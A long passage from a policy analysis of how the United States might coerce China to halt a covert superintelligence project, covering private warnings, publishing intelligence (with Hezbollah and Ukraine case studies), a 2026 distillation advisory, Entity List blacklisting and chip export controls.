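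Inspections would give the sender information about the project but would not delay it. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the sender would be threatening to punish violations it could not detect without inspectors. MIRI says the sender could instead threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI work, but describes this as apparently unprecedented and similar to blackmail. An economic threat could be less extreme. The sender could threaten to withhold chips if the target refuses inspectors, and it would know at once about a refusal.

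The target can also infer something about the sender's resolve from the size of the demand. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager argues that a state making a large demand risks losing a smaller concession it could have had without a fight. Less determined states therefore have a reason to ask for less. A demand for a complete halt would suggest more resolve than a request for an inspection visit, but the target would be more likely to reject it. If the sender is still unsure what the project is doing, asking for inspection first makes more sense.

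### Vague red lines and hidden progress

A red line is a limit that triggers a response when the target crosses it. Critics of MAIM doubt that rivals can draw clear ones around AI development. MIRI notes that a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developer did not intend that. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows even less. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country could expand its computing power and training runs so gradually that no single step would seem to justify a response.

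The target's progress may also be hard to see. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new algorithm that needs little hardware. Arnold's example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had cost much less than comparable US models.

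Arnold also warns that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that work spread across many laboratories and sites is harder to watch. More spying could provoke the target, since the information needed to monitor a project can also help a rival copy it. Inspectors would raise suspicion for the same reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. The two governments could clarify their limits in continuing talks, and if talks failed, early and mild acts of escalation would show where a limit lay. Delaney similarly argues that uncertainty restrains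 Russia, which does not know exactly which flights into NATO airspace would lead the alliance to shoot down its aircraft.

This reply is more convincing for deterrence than for compellence. A government that wants to avoid punishment can stay well away from an uncertain limit. But a government told to stop work already under way needs to know what would count as stopping. A vague demand also makes it easier for the sender to claim later that the target has not done enough.

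MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily, although such limits would delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier limits may be necessary if a recursion leaves too little time to respond, and they hope that better monitoring will make such limits enforceable. This favours private warnings that make demands about chips and data centres rather than about what the models can do.

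### Why compliance must end the pressure

A target has little reason to comply if it expects the same punishment either way. The sender must convince it both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it, but steps that strengthen the threat can weaken the promise. Political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that a sender's power and its reputation for restraint both affect whether the target believes that promise.

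The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 shows what can happen without this assurance. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his 2025 book, Pauly describes how Japan offered concessions in late August and early September, and President Franklin Roosevelt responded by adding conditions. In November, when the Japanese ambassador was again ready to make a deal, Roosevelt added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly acknowledges that a theory of coercion cannot fully explain the decisions of a fanatical and militaristic government.

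Pauly gives several reasons a target may expect punishment even after it complies. One is that the sender may have attached the same penalty to several demands. South Africa refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because its leaders believed that sanctions over apartheid would remain. American chip controls pose a similar problem because they also have a military justification. Beijing would need a specific reason to believe that closing one automated laboratory would get the controls lifted.

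Other actors may also impose punishments that the sender cannot prevent. A US president could promise relief, and Congress could then pass new restrictions. Before Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, legislation had limited congressional oversight of sanctions relief, and Israel had decided against air strikes for the time being.

Compliance can also reveal secrets that lead to further demands. In the 1990s, Iraq's leaders tried to admit only what they thought foreign governments already knew about their weapons programmes. An AI laboratory might fear that inspectors would find its research more advanced than the sender had suspected. Pauly suggests that senders reduce this fear by sharing what they already know, as American and British officials did with Libya before it agreed to disarm in 2003. Burns also told Moscow what the United States knew, but this could not make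 up for weak American leverage.

With AI, the target may suspect the sender only wants time to catch up or pull further ahead. The sender could ease this suspicion by accepting the same limits it demands. Delaney thinks China would probably restrain its own AI development if it were worried enough to sabotage American projects, and that the United States would then be more willing to slow down. Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He doubts such promises would be enough by themselves, because the two governments trust each other too little.

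### Official talks in 2026

Little is public about what American and Chinese officials have told each other about AI in 2026. The clearest known disagreement is over distillation, which Chinese officials defended as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). That dispute is about copying American models, which China could stop doing without halting a project that Washington considers a threat to its survival.

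Wang Yi's October proposal for joint development and governance is not an agreed limit either. Neither government is publicly known to have privately warned the other to stop a particular AI project, but an effective private warning might leave no public trace for years, as the declassified records from South Korea and Taiwan show.

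## Publishing intelligence about a project

If a private warning fails, the sender can publish what its spies have learned. The target then faces questions from other governments, investors and its own citizens, and can no longer change course quietly.

### From secret report to public statement

Officials first choose a finding that serves a particular aim. Intelligence agencies remove the details that would reveal how they got it, and the government releases the rest in a speech, a document or a briefing to journalists. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) distinguishes raw material, such as satellite images and recordings, from finished reports that assess it and from public statements that give only the conclusions. Releasing only the conclusions protects sources best but gives the audience the least to check.

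Suppose an informant reports that a foreign laboratory has put AI systems in charge of its research, and satellite images show a new power line to its data centre. The sender could publish the images and announce the informant's claim as its own assessment. Anyone could confirm the power line, but they would have to take the claim about the research on trust.

Exposing a project that relies on secrecy can deny it the chance to finish before rivals respond. It may also persuade allied governments to agree to measures they had resisted, such as limits on chip sales. Publication may embarrass the target, justify action the sender already plans, or help potential victims protect themselves. Dylan and Maguire add that governments sometimes publish because journalists or independent investigators are about to reveal the matter anyway.

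### Israel and Hezbollah's missile factories

Riemer and Sobelman, two scholars who served in Israeli military intelligence, describe in *Coercive Disclosure* (2019) how Israel publishes intelligence to pressure its adversaries. They argue that a state can make a threat without stating it, by showing an adversary that it can see the adversary's plans. If the state has a record of striking first, the adversary may conclude that an attack is coming. The state can also release its intelligence gradually, increasing the pressure until the adversary gives way.

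The main example is Israel's campaign against missile factories run in Lebanon by Hezbollah, an armed group backed by Iran. Israel was bombing Iranian-backed forces in Syria at the time, but Hezbollah had threatened severe retaliation for any attack in Lebanon, so Israel relied on diplomacy and publicity there.

In 2017 the head of Israeli military intelligence, Herzi Halevi, said publicly that Iran was setting up plants in Lebanon to make precision weapons. Reports of a possible Israeli strike followed, and that September the military's chief of staff said that no precision weapons in Lebanon threatened Israel's strategic assets. Work on the project may have stalled, but Israeli officials were warning about it again by early 2018. In September 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the United Nations General Assembly a map of Beirut marking three secret sites. A senior Israeli intelligence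 official said Hezbollah emptied them within days.

Hezbollah had to find new sites but continued the project, and the speech did little to bring international pressure on Iran. Israel later weakened the group severely by force. *US Intel*, an Asharq Al-Awsat report based on Reuters, describes American assessments that Hezbollah would try to rebuild even after this.

Exposure delayed Hezbollah because it had to abandon the workshops Israel had identified. A laboratory cannot move a large data centre in a few days, and satellites have probably photographed the building already. Publishing the data centre's location would therefore cause little delay. Exposing a network that smuggles chips might cause a longer delay, since the laboratory would have to find new middlemen and routes.

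Riemer and Sobelman (2023), in a journal article also titled *Coercive Disclosure*, accept that the method can fail against a determined opponent or one that can withstand public pressure. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, draw a similar warning from Israel's campaign in the early 1960s against German scientists who worked on Egypt's missile programme. They write that such campaigns can fall short, have effects well beyond their aim, or politically damage the state that began them.

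### The disclosure dilemma

Political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the central difficulty the disclosure dilemma. Spreading information would help a government politically but would also do harm. Riemer and Sobelman explain that an exposed adversary will look for the breach and change its behaviour. A human source may die. The government may also lose information that it would need in a war. Some Israeli officers objected for this reason when the army published maps of Hezbollah positions it had planned to bomb.

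Publishing intelligence can damage later collection for decades. In 1927 Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin's government quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government changed its codes, and for the next two decades British codebreakers had much less success with its most sensitive diplomatic messages. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan cited intercepted Libyan messages to justify an air strike on Libya. According to Dylan and Maguire, this may have alerted Iran that the Swiss encryption machines both countries used were compromised.

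Losing a source inside an AI project could be especially damaging, because the sender needs that source to judge how close the project is to its goal and, if the target promises to stop, whether it has. American officials needed an informant in Taiwan's nuclear programme to be sure that Taiwan had kept its promises. A government that publishes an informant's best material may persuade others but then have no way to check whether the target is keeping an agreement.

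Carnegie and Carson propose a partial solution in their 2019 article on nuclear intelligence. A government can show its evidence to an international organization that can keep secrets, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can then investigate independently. No comparable agency inspects AI laboratories. The government could brief its allies privately, but they might suspect its motives, as several did before Russia invaded Ukraine.

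### The releases before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Jones's *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study published in July 2026, reconstructs how the United States used its intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. He relies largely on press reports and on what officials later told journalists.

In October 2021, Biden's advisers presented him with detailed evidence of Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, which he first shared privately with allies. At the end of that month he briefed the British, French, German and Italian leaders at a summit in Rome, but only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November, after Burns returned from Moscow, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors. French and German officials doubted that Russia had enough troops to occupy Ukraine. The allies asked for more proof, but American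 agencies withheld some to protect their sources.

The White House then began to publish intelligence. A team of officials chose material that might spoil Russian plans or propaganda, and intelligence experts decided what the government could release without revealing sources. Britain set up a similar process. According to Dylan and Maguire, one British insider recalled seeing highly classified material reach his desk one day and the public the next. The main public releases were as follows.

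| Date | What officials disclosed | Audience | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, with a map and satellite photographs | *The Washington Post* | Remove surprise and prepare Western opinion |
| 14 January 2022 | Russian operatives in place to stage an attack on Russia's own side | Reporters at the Pentagon | Discredit a pretext |
| 20 January | Names of four Ukrainians said to be working for Russia | General public | Expose plans for a puppet government |
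| 25 January | British intelligence on a puppet regime, sabotage and staged attacks | UK Parliament | Deter Russia |
| 28 January | Field hospitals and blood supplies near the border | The press | Show that the threat was serious |
| 3 February | A plan to film a fake atrocity with actors and corpses | Reporters at the State Department | Discredit a pretext |
| 11 February | A warning that the invasion could come any day | Americans in Ukraine and the general public | Get US citizens out |
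| 16 February | About 7,000 more Russian troops, despite a claimed withdrawal | The press | Rebut Moscow's claim |
| 17 February | A warning that Russia was inventing reasons to attack | UN Security Council | Make a last attempt to avert war |

The early releases were about troops and equipment, which outsiders could see in commercial satellite images. From mid-January, many were about secret plans. Dylan and Maguire suggest that officials' main aim may have shifted from deterring an invasion to making sure the world blamed Russia for it.

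The secret plans were harder to prove. When State Department spokesman Ned Price described the fake atrocity video, Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked to see the declassified evidence. Price replied that he had just given it, and Lee objected that Price had only made allegations.

### What the releases achieved

The releases did not deter Russia, for much the same reasons that Burns's warning failed. Jones adds that Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight. Publishing the invasion plan took away some of its surprise, but Putin still thought the invasion would work.

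The effect on allies was greater. After about a month of briefings, the sceptical governments agreed to plan for an invasion, though they still doubted one was coming. Several countries agreed on sanctions in the days before the attack. German Chancellor Olaf Scholz seemed to want a fresh start with Moscow in December 2021, but by mid-February he was warning of serious consequences and dismissing Russian claims of genocide as ridiculous. But he would not publicly threaten to cancel the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline until Russia recognized two breakaway regions of Ukraine. French officials suggested almost until the last moment that no invasion was coming.

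It is hard to say how much publication contributed to this change, because allies were also receiving increasingly detailed private briefings and could see the Russian army growing. Dylan and Maguire argue that public releases made it harder for France and Germany to keep their old positions, because their parliaments and media began to ask questions.

The claim that exposure spoiled some of Russia's staged pretexts rests mainly on officials' statements. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was convinced that calling Putin out publicly had delayed the invasion. Officials also told reporters that intercepted messages showed the disclosures had disturbed Russian officers. Jones concludes that the releases "likely" disrupted and delayed Russian plans, but he offers no Russian documents to confirm it. When a predicted fake video never appears, outsiders cannot tell whether exposure stopped it or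 Russia never meant to release it. Russia still staged other incidents, including a car bombing in eastern Ukraine that it blamed on Kyiv.

The releases also had drawbacks for the country they were meant to help. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky worried that repeated warnings would cause panic and damage the economy. American officials at first suggested dates for the attack, then gave vaguer ranges, and finally stopped naming dates. If the build-up had lasted much longer, people might have stopped paying attention to the warnings.

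Publishing intelligence about an AI project may matter most for its effect on the sender's allies. Other countries make many of the chips and machines that such a project needs, and their governments may want evidence before they restrict sales. But an AI project on another continent would probably seem less urgent than the army that European governments saw gathering near their borders.

### The September 2026 distillation advisory

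The nearest AI example is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

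The agencies gave details for each company, alleging, for example, that Moonshot had used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also described a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, through which Chinese companies got round American firms' regional restrictions. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlights the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The agencies did not estimate the true total.

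The public had little means of testing these claims, because the agencies mostly listed the models and skills that each company had targeted, without showing account records or intercepted messages. Some of the dates also do not fit. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied from a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions or a longer period in mind, but discrepancies like this make it easy for a target to cast doubt on the rest. American AI companies can judge the claims better than the public can, because they can search their own records for the suspicious requests.

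The advisory was only partly coercive. The agencies mainly advised American companies to protect themselves by watching for unusual accounts, sharing information, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. These measures could slow the Chinese firms only if the firms found no other way to reach the models. The agencies did not threaten a penalty or ask Beijing to stop a particular project. They described the harm as a threat to American technological leadership, not to national survival.

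The Chinese government responded on the companies' behalf. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears. The commerce ministry gave a longer reply on 9 September. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly on computing power, and promised countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

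Diplomacy continued despite the dispute. The ministry said in the same statement that China was willing to hold the AI talks that the two countries' leaders had agreed on, and Wang Yi made his proposal for joint development the following month.

Russia had denied that it planned to invade, so evidence of an invasion plan made its leaders look dishonest. The commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless, but it also defended distillation as normal. Embarrassment works only if the target, or an audience it cares about, accepts that the exposed conduct is wrong. A government accused of racing towards superintelligence could likewise defend the project as normal, saying that every leading country is developing AI and that the accuser is further ahead. The sender would have a stronger case if the project broke an agreement the target had signed or a promise it had made publicly.

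### What a sender could show about a covert AI project

Commercial satellites photographed Russian tanks and field hospitals, so independent analysts could check Washington's claims against the images. They would find it much harder to check a claim about an AI project, because a building that trains a dangerous model looks the same from above as one that serves a chatbot to millions of customers. The table lists what a government might publish and what would remain uncertain. Its entries are inferences, since no government is known to have published evidence of a covert bid for superintelligence.

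| Evidence | What outsiders could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | The size of the site and its power equipment | What the chips are computing |
| Purchase and shipping records | Buyers, sellers and quantities | Which project uses the chips |
| Internal documents | Whether names and dates match known facts | Whether they are genuine and current |
| A defector's account | Where the person worked, and when | What has happened since they left |
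| Records of requests to the sender's own models | Whether the companies' records agree | Who was behind each account |

The evidence that reveals most about a project's purpose is also the most dangerous to publish. Only a few dozen people might have seen a plan to automate a laboratory's research, and they would all come under suspicion if it appeared in a newspaper. Satellite images put nobody at risk, but they don't establish what a project is for. A claim that a laboratory has crossed a red line would therefore be hard to support in public, more like the American claim about the fake video than the one about Russian troops.

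In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American findings on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction to the UN Security Council, with the CIA director sitting behind him. The weapons did not exist. Nineteen years later, Blinken acknowledged in the same chamber that some people doubted his information because of earlier failures. Russian officials repeatedly cited Iraq, and memories of it contributed to French and German scepticism.

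Russia's invasion proved Blinken right within a week, but a warning about an AI project might never be confirmed so clearly. If the target cancelled the project because of the publicity, it could say the project had never existed. Dylan and Maguire describe a similar case from 1961, when Britain sent troops to Kuwait to prevent an Iraqi attack that British intelligence believed was imminent. No attack came, and observers could not tell whether the troops had prevented it or the intelligence had been wrong. A sender whose warning succeeds may therefore find it harder to persuade anyone next time.

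### When publicity strengthens a project

Publicity can also make it harder for the target's leaders to stop, because it removes the political cover that secrecy gives them in Kurizaki's model. Dylan and Maguire ask whether Putin could have cancelled the invasion without losing face once the United States had announced his plans. During the Cold War, governments often kept quiet about each other's secret operations for this reason. President Truman, for instance, knew Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War but chose not to reveal it.

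An AI project could become a matter of national prestige in the same way. Before exposure, it might be one of several programmes competing for money, and it might have critics inside the government. If a foreign government condemned it, those critics could look disloyal, and the leader might give the project more chips to show that the country would not give in to pressure. China's commerce ministry already describes American complaints about distillation as an attempt to hold other countries back. That argument would be more persuasive at home if Washington demanded that a Chinese project stop.

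Other states might respond by speeding up their own projects, because a credible announcement that one country was close to superintelligence would show every other government that the goal was within reach. Officials in the country that published it might also use it to argue for a faster programme of their own. A detailed disclosure could also show competitors how to catch up. The September advisory, for example, stated that distillation had significantly shortened Chinese companies' development times and reduced their costs, and it listed many of the models and skills those companies had targeted.

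A sender can limit this last danger by choosing what it publishes. If it exposes a chip-smuggling network, suppliers and allied governments learn whom to stop dealing with, while other laboratories learn little that would help them build a better model. Revealing a new training method would help those laboratories much more.

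## Blacklisting companies and laboratories

A blacklist makes it illegal to sell to a listed company or laboratory without a licence, whereas exposing a project's supply network leaves its suppliers free to sell. The United States blacklists mainly through the Commerce Department's Entity List, and over the past several years it has listed Chinese AI companies, server makers and a leading research institute.

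### How the Entity List works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, decides whom to list. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to prove that the company broke a law. According to the US government notice that listed the Chinese AI developer Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025), a 2018 statute also lets the committee act without warning the company or inviting public comment.

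The licence requirement applies to every item covered by US export rules. These include most American goods, software and technical information, and some foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Many of these items, such as an ordinary office server, would otherwise need no licence even for China. Most listings of AI companies carry a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Goods already on their way usually get a grace period, which lasted about a month in Zhipu's case.

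Some listings cover more foreign-made goods than others. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list, can give a company a "footnote 4" designation. This applies a version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. A factory in Taiwan that uses American machines may then need an American licence to supply the listed company. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence received this designation in March 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions to the Entity List*, 2025), but Zhipu's entry does not include it.

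A listed laboratory can still train models on the chips it already has, publish those models, and sell its services to customers, including Americans. The listing does not freeze its bank accounts, and the laboratory can still buy goods that fall outside US rules and download software that others have openly published.

The Defense Department keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing and the companies' standing with investors. It does not impose export licence requirements. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) that the United States added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO to the list in June 2026. An American supplier could still send Alibaba an ordinary server without a licence, because the parent company was not on the Entity List.

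### Listings of AI developers and their suppliers

| Date | Companies | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Sugon, a server maker | Building supercomputers for military users |
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii and other AI companies | Surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
| January 2025 | Zhipu and nine related companies | Advancing military modernization through AI research |
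| January 2025 | Sophgo, a chip designer, and related companies | A chip it had ordered turned up in a Huawei AI processor |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and one other organization | Developing large AI models and chips for defence |
| March 2025 | Six subsidiaries of Inspur, a cloud and server company | Helping to develop supercomputers for military use |
| March 2025 | Nettrix and three other companies | Work on very large supercomputers and manufacturing for Sugon |
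| November 2026 | Megaspeed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and five other companies | Risk of diverting advanced chips |

None of these reasons concerns an AI system that might escape control or give China lasting dominance. The department also did not tell Zhipu which research it objected to or how to get off the list. A government that wanted a laboratory to stop a project would therefore have to pair the listing with a warning.

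It would also need a believable way to lift the listing. A listed company can ask to be removed, and the bureau estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare, but any department on the committee can block the removal. Organizations do get removed when it helps diplomacy. The notice that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organizations, to make energy cooperation with India easier.

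### Subsidiaries, aliases and the Affiliates Rule

For most of the list's history, a listing covered only the named company and any parts of it that were not separate legal entities, such as branch offices. A subsidiary with its own registration could therefore keep buying. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) calls this the "legally distinct" standard.

The United States sometimes blacklisted a company years before its subsidiaries or suppliers. It listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until two years later. Nettrix and three companies listed with it were added almost six years after Sugon, which they had supplied with Intel and Nvidia hardware and Microsoft software, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. The newsletter Sinocism describes Nettrix as an effective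 cutout, a go-between that hides the real customer.

Blacklists are also hard to apply because a company can use many names. The entry for one Inspur subsidiary lists eight aliases, including "Wave", a translation of the company's Chinese name. A supplier has to recognize all of them, and the company can register another.

In September 2025 the bureau issued its Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed companies together held at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a start-up and another owned 20 percent, sales to the start-up would need the same licences as sales to its owners. The strictest restrictions would apply if the owners faced different ones or if a supplier could not work out the exact shares, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2025). Suppliers therefore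 had to investigate who owned their customers.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it on 10 November 2025 for one year, as part of a truce in which China also eased its controls on rare earths. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary needs no special licence unless the subsidiary is also on the list.

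Even in force, the rule would not catch every evader. An owner could reduce its stake to 49 percent, or ask a friend to set up a company with no ownership link. When the bureau announced the first suspension in the Federal Register (2025), it estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year. That is a small number for a rule about the affiliates of every listed company, possibly because many suppliers would rather drop a doubtful customer than apply for a licence they expect officials to refuse.

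### The delay in listing DeepSeek

The committee's vote has no effect until the Commerce Department publishes it. In June 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the department had been holding back listings the committee approved in 2025 for DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. At least 75 were Chinese organizations working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

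A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations and of trying to get American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided blacklisting Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the United States had added nobody to the blacklist since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

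The delay probably mattered less for DeepSeek than for obscure companies. Every American chip supplier has heard of DeepSeek and has reason to be careful, but may know nothing about a small trading company until its name appears on the list. Reuters' sources mentioned dozens of companies that officials had identified for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and others whose parts had turned up in Russian drones.

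The sender could in principle use an approved but unpublished listing as a threat, by telling a laboratory privately that the listing was ready but would not be published if the laboratory admitted inspectors. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that Washington tried this. Global Times quoted a Chinese professor who welcomed the reported delay as a positive signal. Beijing could conclude from the report that American officials would put off a security measure to protect a trade truce. A government that later wanted to use a listing to convey alarm about an AI project would first have to overcome that impression.

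### Megaspeed and the renting of chips

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, to its Entity List, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The department cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog report that quotes the rule, points out that the department did not say any diversion had taken place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

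One of the six was Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the connection through company and customs records that Bloomberg obtained. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. That June it paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit on rented computing power, which is normal in that business. Alibaba called the listing erroneous, said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the listing by every legal means.

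A blacklisted laboratory can get around the listing by renting chips, because the supplier exports them to the data centre's owner rather than to the laboratory. Officials could respond by listing the owner too, if they can find it. Alibaba was not on the Entity List, so Apex had no listing to evade in 2024, but a listed company could make the same kind of deal.

The case also shows that a listing can take a long time. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. The official listing came 17 months later. By then Megaspeed had lost its direct supply of Nvidia chips, but it could keep running the chips it had already imported. A project that needed only a year would have finished while the investigation was still going on.

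Blacklisting a company in a third country also depends partly on the host government. Commerce agents checked Megaspeed's site with help from Singaporean police. A less cooperative government could have made the evidence much harder to gather. After the listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American export controls.

### Zhipu after its listing

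Zhipu is the best test of blacklisting among AI developers, because it was already well known when the United States listed it and has published models since. *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the company called the decision baseless and said it had all the core technology it needed. The year before, it had raised 3 billion yuan (about $409 million) at a valuation of more than $2.7 billion. MLex, a legal news service, expected the listing to affect business confidence and foreign partnerships (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025).

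The company, known internationally as Z.AI, released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run, in July 2025, six months after it was blacklisted. In January 2026 it still raised more than $500 million from investors by selling shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The American agencies that published the September 2026 advisory accused it of distilling US models, so in their view it still had access to those models 20 months after it was blacklisted.

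So the listing did not close the laboratory or cut off its funding. It is harder to say whether it slowed Zhipu's work. The company had good reason to reassure customers in January 2025, and its later growth coincided with a boom in AI investment that also lifted companies the United States had not listed. Nobody can observe how good its models would have been with easier access to American hardware. Evidence on other listed AI developers also consists mostly of individual cases and expert opinion, so researchers cannot use it to separate the effect of a listing from that of the chip controls on China as a whole.

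### What a listing adds to country-wide controls

When Zhipu was added to the list, chip sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. The United States widened these controls in November 2026. Sellers now also need a licence to supply data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The wider controls took effect days before the Megaspeed listing.

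| What the laboratory wants | Unlisted | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Seller needs a licence | Seller needs a licence and will probably not get one |
| Ordinary American servers, parts and software | Usually no licence | Seller needs a licence and will probably not get one |
| Foreign-made goods produced with US technology | Licence for advanced chips and some other goods | Licence for more goods if the listing has footnote 4 |
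| Large amounts of rented computing power | Data centre's chip supplier needs a licence | Little change |
| Goods outside US rules and openly published software | No licence | No licence |

A listing therefore mainly adds restrictions on the ordinary equipment around the AI chips. A laboratory can often replace this equipment with Chinese or other foreign products, though doing so takes money and engineering time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a listing left a laboratory with a fifth less computing power than it would otherwise have had. At the fourfold and threefold growth rates used earlier, the loss would delay its project by about a month, or less if the government gave it chips from other users.

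A listing matters more if Washington loosens its general export controls. If it let China buy better chips as a concession in trade talks, an unlisted laboratory might get a license to buy them, while a listed one would still face a presumption of denial. A listing also signals to banks, universities and suppliers that the company is a risky partner, and some may end dealings that remain legal.

A blacklist would add the most where the sender has no general controls on trade with the target's country. The sender could then cut off one laboratory without restricting other trade, which would make its objection much clearer than a ban on a whole industry would. But the target's government could move the staff and the work to a new institute under another name, which the sender would then have to identify and list. If the listing committee needs months or years to act, a fast project could stay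 ahead of the list.

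## Cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment

A blacklisted laboratory can reopen under another name, but it still needs chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A government with power over those companies can hold back every AI project in a rival country, including projects it does not know about. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022.

### How companies make an AI chip

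Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Both rely on foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies.

A foundry needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. These machines can print the finest circuits in a single pass, and ASML has never delivered one to China. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, uses them to make Nvidia's chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to print its finest layers in several passes with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips.

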